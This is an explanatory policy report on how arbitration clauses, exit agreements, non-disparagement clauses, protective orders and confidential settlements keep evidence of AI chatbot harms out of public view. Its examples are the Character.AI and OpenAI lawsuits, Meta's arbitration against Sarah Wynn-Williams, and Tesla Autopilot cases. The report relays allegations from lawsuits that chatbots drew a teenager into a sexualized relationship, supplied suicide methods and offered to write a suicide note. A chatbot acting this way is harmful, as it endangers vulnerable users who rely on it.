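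Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Forty attorneys general then asked the court to protect children in any sale of the business (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026).

### Why many injury suits are still in open court

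The 13 coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco are public even though OpenAI has an arbitration clause. One possible reason is the age of some users, although courts disagree about how much protection minors have. In *Orellana v. Roblox Corporation*, a mother alleged that three children were addicted to video games, and a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida granted Epic Games' request for arbitration in March 2025. Six months later, a judge in the same Texas district as A.F.'s case reached the opposite result in *Bishop v. SZ DJI*. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's newsletter *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2025), the minor successfully canceled the arbitration clause in an app, and the clause also did not bind the people who had never signed it.

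Disputes over arbitration can be slow even when the company loses. In *Uhl v. Roblox* (2025), the lawsuit was 23 months old when a federal judge in California refused to order arbitration. A child injured by ChatGPT may have a quicker route than J.F. had, because OpenAI's terms let a court rule on enforceability, so OpenAI would find it harder to argue that only an arbitrator can decide whether a minor may cancel the contract.

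Parents can weaken this protection by signing for their children. In Texas, a parent can bind a child to arbitration by signing an agreement on the child's behalf, according to Haynes Boone's *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2026). OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission. A company could argue that a parent who set up the account had accepted the terms for the child, although giving permission is not the same as signing an agreement.

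Relatives who never used the chatbot can argue that they never accepted its terms, but the strength of that argument depends on whose claim they bring. A mother who sues on her son's behalf over his injuries is bringing his claim, so Character.AI argued that A.F. was bound by the contract J.F. accepted. A mother who sues for her own loss after her son's death has a better case for staying in court, although states differ on whether his contract covers that claim too. The husband in the alleged ChatGPT murder plot has the strongest case because the claim is his own.

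Adults who did use the chatbot may be able to argue that they never properly agreed to the terms. J.F. had to tick a box, but ChatGPT's homepage has only a line saying that anyone who sends a message accepts the terms. *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, a blog post by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, points out that a user could type a question and send it without reading that line. The post discusses a proposed class action from May 2026, which accuses OpenAI of letting third parties collect what people typed into ChatGPT. The plaintiff estimates that millions of people are affected and seeks damages under a law that allows $5,000 per violation. If the court finds that users never accepted the terms, the case could go ahead in public on behalf of all of them. The argument is probably weaker for someone who had to accept the terms when opening an account.

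Companies that did not sign the terms can also try to use them, as Google did in Texas. ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, claiming that it had a secret agreement with OpenAI that raised the price of their subscriptions. Microsoft argued that ChatGPT's arbitration clause covered the dispute. The subscribers replied that Microsoft had no right to invoke it (Koenig, 2026, *ChatGPT Users Say Microsoft Can't Duck Antitrust Suit*). At a hearing in April 2026, Judge Casey Pitts questioned Microsoft's argument but gave no sign of how the court would rule (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*).

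The wording of OpenAI's 2026 terms does not help Microsoft much. The liability cap expressly protects OpenAI's suppliers and affiliates, but the arbitration section mentions only "you and OpenAI". If Microsoft won anyway, an injured user could find it harder to get a public hearing by suing a chatbot developer's business partners.

Finally, a company may choose not to enforce its arbitration clause. Every version of Character.AI's terms has required arbitration, yet Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her 14-year-old son was in a Florida federal court from October 2024 until the company agreed to settle it in January 2026. Trying to force a bereaved parent into private arbitration brings bad publicity, and failing can encourage other families to sue. A company facing many similar suits may also prefer to argue the main legal questions once, before one judge, rather than pay for dozens of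 arbitrations.

Most of these ways out of arbitration help children and bereaved relatives. An adult who opened an account, survived and wants compensation has fewer of them, and is less likely to attract attention that makes a company hesitate to enforce the clause. Public court files therefore probably include too few injured adults, relative to deaths and injured children, to show a regulator what harm chatbots typically do.

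## Secrecy and non-disparagement clauses for departing staff

Former staff of an AI developer may know why a safeguard failed, and the company can no longer fire them for talking about it. Technology companies therefore often ask departing staff to sign an exit agreement, a contract that settles what each side owes the other and limits what the person leaving may say afterwards.

### What a leaver signs

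In most exit agreements, the departing employee receives money in return for a release, a promise not to sue over anything that has already happened. The release alone keeps a good deal of information off the public record. Many agreements add an NDA and a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism even when it is based entirely on public facts.

Meta made such an agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's director of global public policy, after firing her in August 2017. According to Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026), signing kept her family's health insurance in place and let her claim back more than $300,000 she had spent on executives' travel and other business costs. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports Meta's statement that she accepted a $780,000 payout.

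In return, she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta's staff, products or management. The company made a similar promise about her. The clause has no end date, and Meta now seeks $50,000 for each breach as liquidated damages, a preset sum that doesn't require proof of a loss.

Secrecy about technology is easier to defend than a ban on criticism. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that the company takes reasonable steps to protect. The law forbids leaking one even if the employee signed nothing. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that without that protection, a rival could get a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring one person with access to them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help someone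 misuse it. Neither reason applies to an opinion about how a company treats safety.

The researcher in the earlier example, who lost a job after objecting to a skipped hacking test, would face different rules depending on what they wanted to say.

| Statement | Trade secret law | Typical NDA | Non-disparagement clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company trained the model | Forbids it | Forbids it | Usually irrelevant |
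| That the company skipped a test its own policy requires | Probably allows it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| That the company's published safety report is careless | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids it |

A regulator would most want to hear about the skipped test, but the opinion about the published report is also useful because few people outside the company know which parts of the report to doubt.

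### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity units that they earned, or vested, over several years. Vested equity normally belongs to the employee. But OpenAI told departing staff in an exit letter that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units, according to documents that Vox obtained in May 2024. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. The release came with a lifelong ban on criticizing OpenAI, and admitting that the agreement existed was also a breach.

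The units were often worth millions of dollars. Because OpenAI was a private company, former staff could usually cash them in only through sales that it organized. Under the company documents, OpenAI could decide who took part, so it could punish a critic by excluding them from a sale, without going to court.

The equity provision dated from 2019, but people who signed could not warn their colleagues about the terms. The terms became public largely because Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He left in April 2024 and expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. He said so on the online forum LessWrong, and his post spread widely, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. The journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement in Vox on May 17.

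Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He apologized for the provision and wrote that he "did not know this was happening", in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

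Piper then published company documents with both men's signatures. The signatures do not prove that the men read the documents, but the letter Kwon signed plainly stated the 60-day condition. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in a 2025 court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor.

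OpenAI backed down within a week of the first story. It said it would never cancel vested equity, would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and would release former employees from existing ones, according to Windows Central. It made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticize each other. That exception could matter because people who could negotiate a mutual promise are likely to be senior and to know a lot.

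This has been OpenAI's stated policy since. An ordinary departing employee keeps their equity and may criticize the company, but must still protect its confidential information. The policy does not bind other developers. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that the law that allowed OpenAI to propose the old terms did not change.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

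In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn about artificial intelligence". They asked developers to stop enforcing bans on risk-related criticism and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for staff who go public after other channels fail, though they accepted that companies may protect trade secrets. They thought ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because these laws "focus on illegal activity" and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

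The letter contained few new facts about safety. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the signatories' agreements with their employers might explain why. OpenAI responded that it agreed that rigorous debate is needed and pointed to its anonymous hotline. Employees can use a hotline to report a concern to the company, but in the skipped-test case the company already knows.

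In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices what companies tell investors. They said that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. The complaint did not concern OpenAI's models, but the SEC can fine a company over its contracts.

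### What Anthropic and Meta disclosed

Anthropic disclosed its own clauses that month, after a LessWrong user alleged that it had secret non-disparagement agreements too. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied on the forum that Anthropic had never tied such clauses to vested equity but had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this practice conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic had been removing the clauses since June.

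McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed was free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns. That promise is weaker than a full release because a former employee who wanted to criticize Anthropic's lobbying, for instance, would have to judge whether that counted as a safety concern.

Meta's board told shareholders in 2022 that the company did not require employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would stop staff from discussing workplace conduct. The board was responding to a shareholder proposal that Wynn-Williams had helped organize. She says she took the statement to cover people like her, since it made no exception for former employees or earlier contracts. But the statement referred to employment agreements, and she had signed her non-disparagement clause when she left. It is unclear what Google DeepMind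 and SpaceXAI ask of departing staff.

### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

In her memoir, *Careless People*, Wynn-Williams accuses Facebook executives of sexual harassment, courting the Chinese government with access to user data, and targeting advertisements at unhappy teenagers. Her publisher announced the book in March 2025. Two days later, Meta filed for arbitration under a clause in the 2017 exit agreement and asked for an emergency order.

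The American Arbitration Association can appoint an emergency arbitrator before anyone has chosen a regular one. In this case it appointed Nicholas Gowen, who held a hearing on March 11, the day the book came out in the United States, and ruled the next day. Wynn-Williams did not attend. She says Meta sent the notice to an email address that no longer worked, then sent the order to her current one.

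Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Gowen found Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order. He barred Wynn-Williams from promoting the book and from criticizing Meta, whether or not she believed the criticism to be true. He also told her to retract earlier critical comments where she could. He did not decide whether anything in the book broke the agreement.

The order could not stop the book, because the publisher had never signed the agreement, and *Careless People* became a bestseller. But it did stop the author from answering questions about the book. Meta, which had won the order in a private hearing, posted it on its own website. Its spokesman called the book false and defamatory, and the author could not reply.

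**How far she could still talk to officials**

Wynn-Williams had sent the SEC a 78-page report in April 2024 and had complained to the Justice Department in March 2025. On April 9, four weeks after the emergency order, she testified before a Senate subcommittee. Meta declined to tell a reporter whether it would seek penalties for her testimony.

On March 31 Gowen refused to lift the order and suggested that Wynn-Williams could not hold "informal discussions with legislators" in the United States and Europe, because the legislators might repeat the book's claims in public. *Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta*, from her publisher Pan Macmillan, says that the order barred her from any engagement with the UK Parliament. A committee usually talks to a potential witness privately before deciding whether to hold a hearing, so a ban on informal talks could prevent some testimony.

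**The dispute in 2026**

After a pause for mediation, Meta complained in March 2026 that Wynn-Williams was promoting the book by appearing at British events. She says she spoke there about subjects such as AI and digital warfare and never mentioned Meta or the book. Meta asked for $1,500 per violation of the order, on top of the $50,000 it already sought for each breach of the contract.

The regular arbitrator said in April that she would probably violate the order by appearing where she should know her presence was likely to encourage sales. She then sat silently through a panel at the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales. Meta asked for further penalties, partly because the other two panelists were critics of the company. It also wanted an advance list of her future appearances.

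She sued Meta in federal court in California on June 25, as Ortutay (2026) reported. Her main constitutional argument is that the order is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has shown it to be unlawful, which American judges rarely allow. Meta responds that she agreed to settle such disputes by arbitration and accepted the money. The First Amendment limits the government, not private companies, so her argument depends largely on whether an arbitrator's order must meet the same standard as a judge's. Federal law also lets courts cancel arbitration decisions only on narrow grounds, such as an arbitrator exceeding his powers.

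She also relies on the federal law that lets people with sexual harassment claims avoid predispute arbitration agreements. Meta could object that she signed after the alleged harassment, or that its claim is about a broken promise rather than harassment. She could answer that there was no dispute about a book when she signed in 2017.

The arbitrator scheduled the full hearing for October 2026. The order was still in force in early December, according to *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026).

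By combining the non-disparagement clause with the arbitration clause, Meta got a gag order in five days, and the order has lasted more than a year and a half. Without the arbitration clause, Meta would have had to ask a judge in open court to ban the speech, and judges have a strong tradition of refusing such requests. Meta also needed the non-disparagement clause, because otherwise it would have had no promise of silence to enforce.

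### Laws that already override these clauses

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from telling the agency's staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report breaks the rule. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements required departing employees to waive their right to whistleblower awards.

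Those awards are a strong incentive. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million each, according to Bullock and Arnold. Wynn-Williams's exit agreement barred her from recovering money from a claim an agency brought on her behalf, and she argues that this term also breaks the rule. But the rule protects only reports to the SEC about securities law violations. It would protect a researcher who told the SEC that a developer had lied to investors about a safety test, but not one who told a newspaper.

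California Labor Code section 1102.5 covers a wider range of wrongdoing. It protects workers who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, either to the government or inside the company, and it forbids employers from adopting policies against such reports. Most of the leading American AI developers are based in California, so the Institute for Law & AI calls this their employees' most important existing protection. Its main weakness is that it covers only reports of lawbreaking. If no law required the skipped hacking test, section 1102.5 might not protect the researcher. California's newer AI law, SB 53, fills part of that gap.

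The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, provided that the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. So the researcher could show an official the test plans if skipping the test was illegal, but could not safely post them online.

Labor law can protect some public criticism of an employer. The National Labor Relations Board ruled in 2023 that an employer breaks the law merely by offering workers an exit agreement with a broad ban on criticism. Wynn-Williams, a former director of global policy at Meta, cites a 2024 board decision about the company's wording. The law does not cover supervisors, so she argues in her complaint that she could not hire or discipline anyone without approval. The law also protects talk about working conditions, and a chatbot's effect on its users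 is not obviously a working condition. The board's majority tends to change with the presidency, and new majorities often reverse earlier rulings, so this protection is less secure than a statute.

Courts can refuse to enforce a contract that conflicts with public policy, meaning a clear public interest that the law already recognizes. A judge might well decide that a company cannot pay for silence about a serious danger. But the outcome depends on the state and the facts, and a potential whistleblower has to decide whether to speak before knowing how a judge will rule.

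### Why a doubtful clause still silences people

OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism may never have been enforceable. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI offered departing staff equity they had already earned. Yet the terms stayed largely secret for about five years.

Former staff probably stay silent because they could lose a lot of money if they misjudge the risk of speaking. For example, if a former researcher has $2 million in equity and thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the company could take it, speaking has an expected cost of $200,000, before legal fees. The researcher bears all of that cost, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. A company with many lawyers can also afford to bring a case it expects to lose, and it has more reason to do so if the case could deter other employees from speaking.

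The best measurements come from a different kind of clause, the noncompete, which bars an employee from joining a competitor. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara used survey data on about 11,500 American workers in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020). Workers with noncompetes were less likely to move to a competitor, even in states whose courts do not enforce the clauses. Many named the noncompete as an important reason for turning down an offer. Workers who expected their employer to sue were more likely to have turned one down.

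Telling workers that a clause is unenforceable only partly removes its effect. In a later study, *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2024), Prescott and Starr told workers whether their noncompetes were enforceable. This changed what the workers believed, but some still gave weight to a clause they now knew was unenforceable. If gag clauses work the same way, a law that makes them unenforceable but lets companies keep them in contracts would leave some people silent. The effect on speech could be even larger, because workers usually gain nothing by ignoring a gag clause, whereas ignoring a noncompete usually gets them a better job.

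AI insiders may know little about their rights. Most employees AIWI surveyed at leading developers did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with the group's founder. People who answer the survey are probably more interested in whistleblowing than their colleagues, so the share among all employees who don't know could be higher. Someone who has never heard of their company's policy is unlikely to know the exceptions in Rule 21F-17.

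Although Wynn-Williams has expert lawyers, her complaint says she has turned down more than 200 invitations to speak about or promote the book. In a November 2026 *Guardian* essay quoted by Wilkins, she wrote, "You worry which word will produce the next legal letter." Her case is extreme because both a contract and an arbitrator's order bind her. But other former employees can see what happened to her, and most of them don't have a bestseller or a legal team.

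Some insiders avoid the risk by staying anonymous. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which people anonymously raised AI safety concerns through journalists. These disclosures made public some facts that exit agreements and NDAs would have kept private. But they are harder for a regulator to use, because an official cannot easily ask an anonymous source for test results.

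## Confidential settlements and sealed court evidence

Even if a researcher has promised an AI developer to stay silent, a judge can order the researcher to testify when an injured user sues, and can order the company to hand over its internal memos. The public may still learn nothing from this evidence, because a protective order can restrict the documents to the lawyers, and a settlement can then end the case before a trial makes them public.

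### How the documents stay private

A federal judge may issue a protective order for "good cause", a fairly low standard that covers trade secrets as well as embarrassment and undue expense. Usually the two sides draft the order together, and the judge signs it before seeing any of the documents. Each side can then stamp its own papers "confidential", and the judge reviews a stamp only if somebody objects. A stricter stamp, "attorneys' eyes only", bars the opposing lawyers from showing a document even to their own client.

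The injured user's lawyers have little reason to object to the confidentiality stamps. They can already read the documents, and disputing thousands of stamps would delay the case without increasing what their client might win.

The Supreme Court approved this kind of secrecy in *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984). The leader of a small religious group had sued two newspapers for defamation, and the newspapers wanted to publish what they learned in discovery about the group's members and donors. The Court held that a judge with good cause could forbid this, because the newspapers had the information only through the court's power to compel it. They could still publish the same facts if they learned them elsewhere. In the invented fasting case, the user's lawyers could not give a reporter their copy of the engineer's memo, but the reporter could print it if the engineer provided it.

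A protective order can also keep the memo from the next victim's lawyers and from regulators, unless the order allows sharing. Many orders require both sides to return or destroy confidential documents when the case ends, so the lawyers who read the memo may have to give it up. If the fasting case settles a month before the company would have asked for summary judgment, the court file may contain only the complaint, the protective order, some scheduling papers and a dismissal.

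### Who can challenge a seal

Once somebody files a document with the court, the public has a presumptive right to see it, so the side that wants it kept secret has to justify the secrecy. How hard that is depends on the court and on what the document is for.

Federal courts in California require "compelling reasons" to seal a document attached to a motion that is more than tangentially related to the merits of the case. For other motions, such as those in a discovery dispute, good cause is enough. The appeals court set out this test in *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group* (2016), in which drivers said that a faulty part could make their vehicles stall. A safety group outside the case asked to see the sealed evidence. The trial judge applied the good cause standard, and the appeals court reversed.

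California's state courts, where the coordinated ChatGPT suits are, also make it hard to seal records. The judge must find that an overriding interest outweighs public access and that there is a substantial probability of harm to that interest without the seal. The seal must cover no more than necessary, and there must be no less restrictive way to protect the interest. But this rule does not apply to papers filed only for a discovery dispute.

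Reporters, advocacy groups and people with similar lawsuits can ask to join a case solely to unseal records, sometimes after it has settled. In *Chicago Tribune v. Bridgestone/Firestone* (2001), news organizations sought a tire company's documents from a settled suit over a college football player's death. The appeals court sent the dispute back for the trial judge to decide whether the documents contained trade secrets.

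Such challenges are probably much rarer than the secrecy they could undo. An outsider has to know that the case exists, pay a lawyer, and argue about a document without having read it. After a settlement, neither side may have any interest in helping. The challenges also can't make public a memo that nobody filed with the court.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024, seven months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn him into a sexualized relationship and failed to respond properly when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

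Character.AI asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly on the ground that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of the claims and was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy, and one trial judge's answer does not bind another. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* therefore goes a little too far in crediting the litigation with establishing that chatbot apps can be products under liability law. Still, the ruling let the case go forward and gave other families' lawyers an argument to copy. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reported three new complaints that September.

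In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), a statement to a Senate subcommittee the same month, Garcia said that her lawyers had read in discovery what Sewell wrote in the minutes before his death, and had referred to it in a recent court filing. She said she could not read it herself because the company claimed that the messages were confidential "trade secrets".

It is hard to see how they could be, since a boy's last words are of no use to a competitor. The chatbot's replies might reveal something about how the company instructs its characters, but the company shows such replies to millions of users. Under a typical protective order, though, a company can keep a document from a parent immediately by stamping it confidential, and the other side has to start any dispute. Garcia asked Congress to guarantee parents access to their children's data.

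A court filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. One was the Texas case of A.F., which had returned from arbitration a few months earlier. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The filings contained no admission of liability, and lawyers for the families and Character.AI declined to comment, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*.

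Nearly a week later, Character.AI and the law center that represented the families issued a joint statement. It said the families would continue their education and advocacy work, and it praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps with regard to AI safety and teens". Four months earlier, Garcia had told the Senate that the company's conduct was reckless. The change of tone is not evidence of a non-disparagement clause, and nobody has reported one.

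| | What became public | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| That a complaint exists | All five settled lawsuits | Any claims that the company settled before a lawsuit |
| What it alleges | The complaints, including examples of chats | |
| Internal documents | References in court filings to Sewell's last messages | The full messages, which Garcia had still not seen in September 2025, and any other evidence that stayed in discovery |
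| Outcome | The May 2025 ruling, the fact of settlement and the joint statement | The payments, any promised safety changes and any limits on what the families may say |
| Pattern across complaints | Similar allegations from families in several states | How many similar reports the company had received |

No jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. Character.AI had barred users under 18 from open-ended chats before the settlements, but outsiders can't tell whether the settlements require the company to keep that restriction.

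Some company information has since come out through state governments, which the families' settlements did not bind. Several states began investigating after the 2024 wrongful death suit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Kentucky sued the company the day after the settlement filing in Florida. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), Kentucky's complaint cited company records of more than 21.6 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18.

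The attorneys general also say that Character.AI's data includes risk scores for users the company had flagged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). A score could show that the company had noticed a user was in danger, but the public does not know what the scores measured or what the company did about them.

The bankruptcy could reveal more, because a company in Chapter 11, the form of bankruptcy Character.AI chose, normally has to list its debts and recent payments. An unpaid settlement might appear there unless the judge allows the company to withhold it. Character.AI had not filed those lists by mid-October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company partly blamed its legal costs for the bankruptcy, but Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that it admitted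 the business was unsustainable even without them, so the settlements don't fully explain the bankruptcy.

The sale may also split up the evidence. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named a buyer that would take over the platform and its users' chat histories, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. The court had scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8. If the sale goes through, an injured user's lawyers may first have to find out who holds the records.

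### Two Tesla crashes

Two lawsuits over Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, show what a trial can add. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed while the driver is supposed to stay alert.

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. His family sued, and Tesla settled in April 2024, just before trial. Tesla asked the court to seal the amount, arguing that other claimants might take it as evidence that the company was liable.

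The public record of the crash is still substantial. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reported in 2020 that Autopilot steered the car out of its lane toward the barrier. It found that Huang did not react, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone, and it criticized how Tesla checked whether drivers were paying attention. The lawsuit added a deposition in which Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, said the company had staged a 2016 video promoting its self-driving technology. But no jury weighed this evidence or decided how much Tesla was to blame.

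The second crash happened in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot when he reached for a dropped phone. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The resulting case against Tesla went to trial in federal court in Miami in July 2025.

Part of the trial concerned key crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs it could not find. An expert working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes of the collision. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything. Whether or not that is true, regulators could learn from the case that a company may hold better accident data than it produces when asked.

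The jury put 33 percent of the blame on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. A later filing showed that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial. If Tesla had accepted, the public might never have heard the testimony about the data.

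Comparing the two cases suggests that a settlement hides less when a public agency has already investigated. But two cases can't show how much settlements hide in general, and these differ in more than how they ended, since Huang was driving while Benavides and Angulo were bystanders. Public agencies can investigate aviation and highway deaths, but no federal agency routinely investigates deaths linked to chatbots and publishes its findings. In a chatbot case, the lawsuit may be the only way for outsiders to get the company's documents.

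Social media companies have also settled shortly before trial. When Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, contrasted them with social media companies that were weeks away from a major trial over harm to teenagers. By June, YouTube had reached a confidential settlement a month before another scheduled trial in Los Angeles, as Patton (2026) reported in *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*. (A bellwether is a test case that helps both sides estimate what many similar cases are worth.)

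That autumn, Meta settled during jury selection for the second Los Angeles bellwether trial, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap, the only remaining defendant, settled before the court had finished choosing a jury. Both companies settled even though the industry had been willing to fight an earlier trial.

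### What lawsuits have revealed about OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had talked to ChatGPT for months about feeling numb and depressed. The complaint alleges that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods and offered to write a suicide note, according to *The attorney who's been ahead of big tech for decades*, an article on the website of Edelson, the family's law firm.

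Adam's parents also allege in the complaint that OpenAI cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, to release it before a competing Google product. They say that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended the conversations. In an amended complaint, they argued that OpenAI had weakened its instructions on suicide before Adam's death, citing successive versions of the guidelines it had published for its models.

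Most of this rested on Adam's chats, the public guidelines and earlier press reports about the hurried testing, all of which the family could get without secret documents. The complaint is therefore better evidence of what ChatGPT wrote than of why OpenAI made its choices, which only internal emails and test results could show.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It responded in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. It filed fuller chat transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. Sensitivity is a better reason for secrecy than Character.AI's claim to trade secrets, since the chats concern a dead child's mental health. But because of the seal, outsiders can't check either side's selection of quotations. The case was ongoing in January 2026, according to Nolan.

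Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has revealed more from inside the company, although the case is about something else. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, alleged that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Before the trial, the court file included a deposition of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had written a 52-page memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Sutskever acknowledged that much of his information came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, which makes the memo weaker evidence than its length suggests.

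The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and jurors saw recorded testimony from Murati. She said Altman had told her that a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews models before release, because OpenAI's legal department had decided so. She said she checked with the company's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and then made sure the board reviewed the model.

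This account resembles the hypothetical researcher's complaint about a skipped test, and an exit agreement or NDA would normally keep it private. But it is one executive's recollection of a dispute in 2023, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI reviews models now.

Musk lost in May because the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding. Musk said he would appeal. The trial put testimony about safety reviews on the public record, but the court did not decide whether the safety concerns were justified. The case probably reached trial because Musk is extremely rich and runs a competing AI company, so he could afford to refuse a settlement, which few injured users or dismissed researchers can do.

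### How common is the secrecy?

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, examined 288,846 civil cases in 52 federal districts for *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court* (2004). It found sealed settlement agreements in 1,270 of them, or 0.44 percent. In 97 percent of those cases, the complaint was open to the public.

The study counted only settlement agreements filed with a court, so its low figure does not show that secret settlements are rare. Most settlements are never filed. The two sides sign a private contract and tell the court that the case is over, and the judge does not need to see the terms. People mainly file an agreement when the law requires a judge to approve it, as it often does when the injured person is a child, or when they want the same court to enforce it.

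Suppose 1,000 injury lawsuits end in a year, 500 of them in confidential settlements. Only ten of those settlements need a judge's approval, and judges seal four. A researcher who read every court file would find four sealed agreements, or 0.4 percent of the cases, although half the cases ended in a confidential settlement. The researcher would also miss every claim that a company paid before anyone sued.

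The Center's figure is good evidence that federal courts rarely seal settlement agreements, but it gives almost no indication of how many settlements are confidential, because private contracts can't be counted from court files. So a sunshine law, which restricts secrecy in court files or settlements, would miss most of these agreements if it covered only court filings.

In *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019), Reuters reviewed the 115 largest defective-product cases that federal courts had consolidated over about 20 years. Each case combined many people's lawsuits before one judge. In about half of the cases, judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health or safety. Those cases covered nearly 250,000 individual lawsuits over deaths and injuries.

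Reuters looked at the largest product cases, in which companies produce many documents and have the most to lose, so its rate should not be applied to ordinary lawsuits. The reporters also had to judge from the outside whether sealed material concerned safety. They may therefore have included some harmless documents, but they thought it more likely that they had missed cases.

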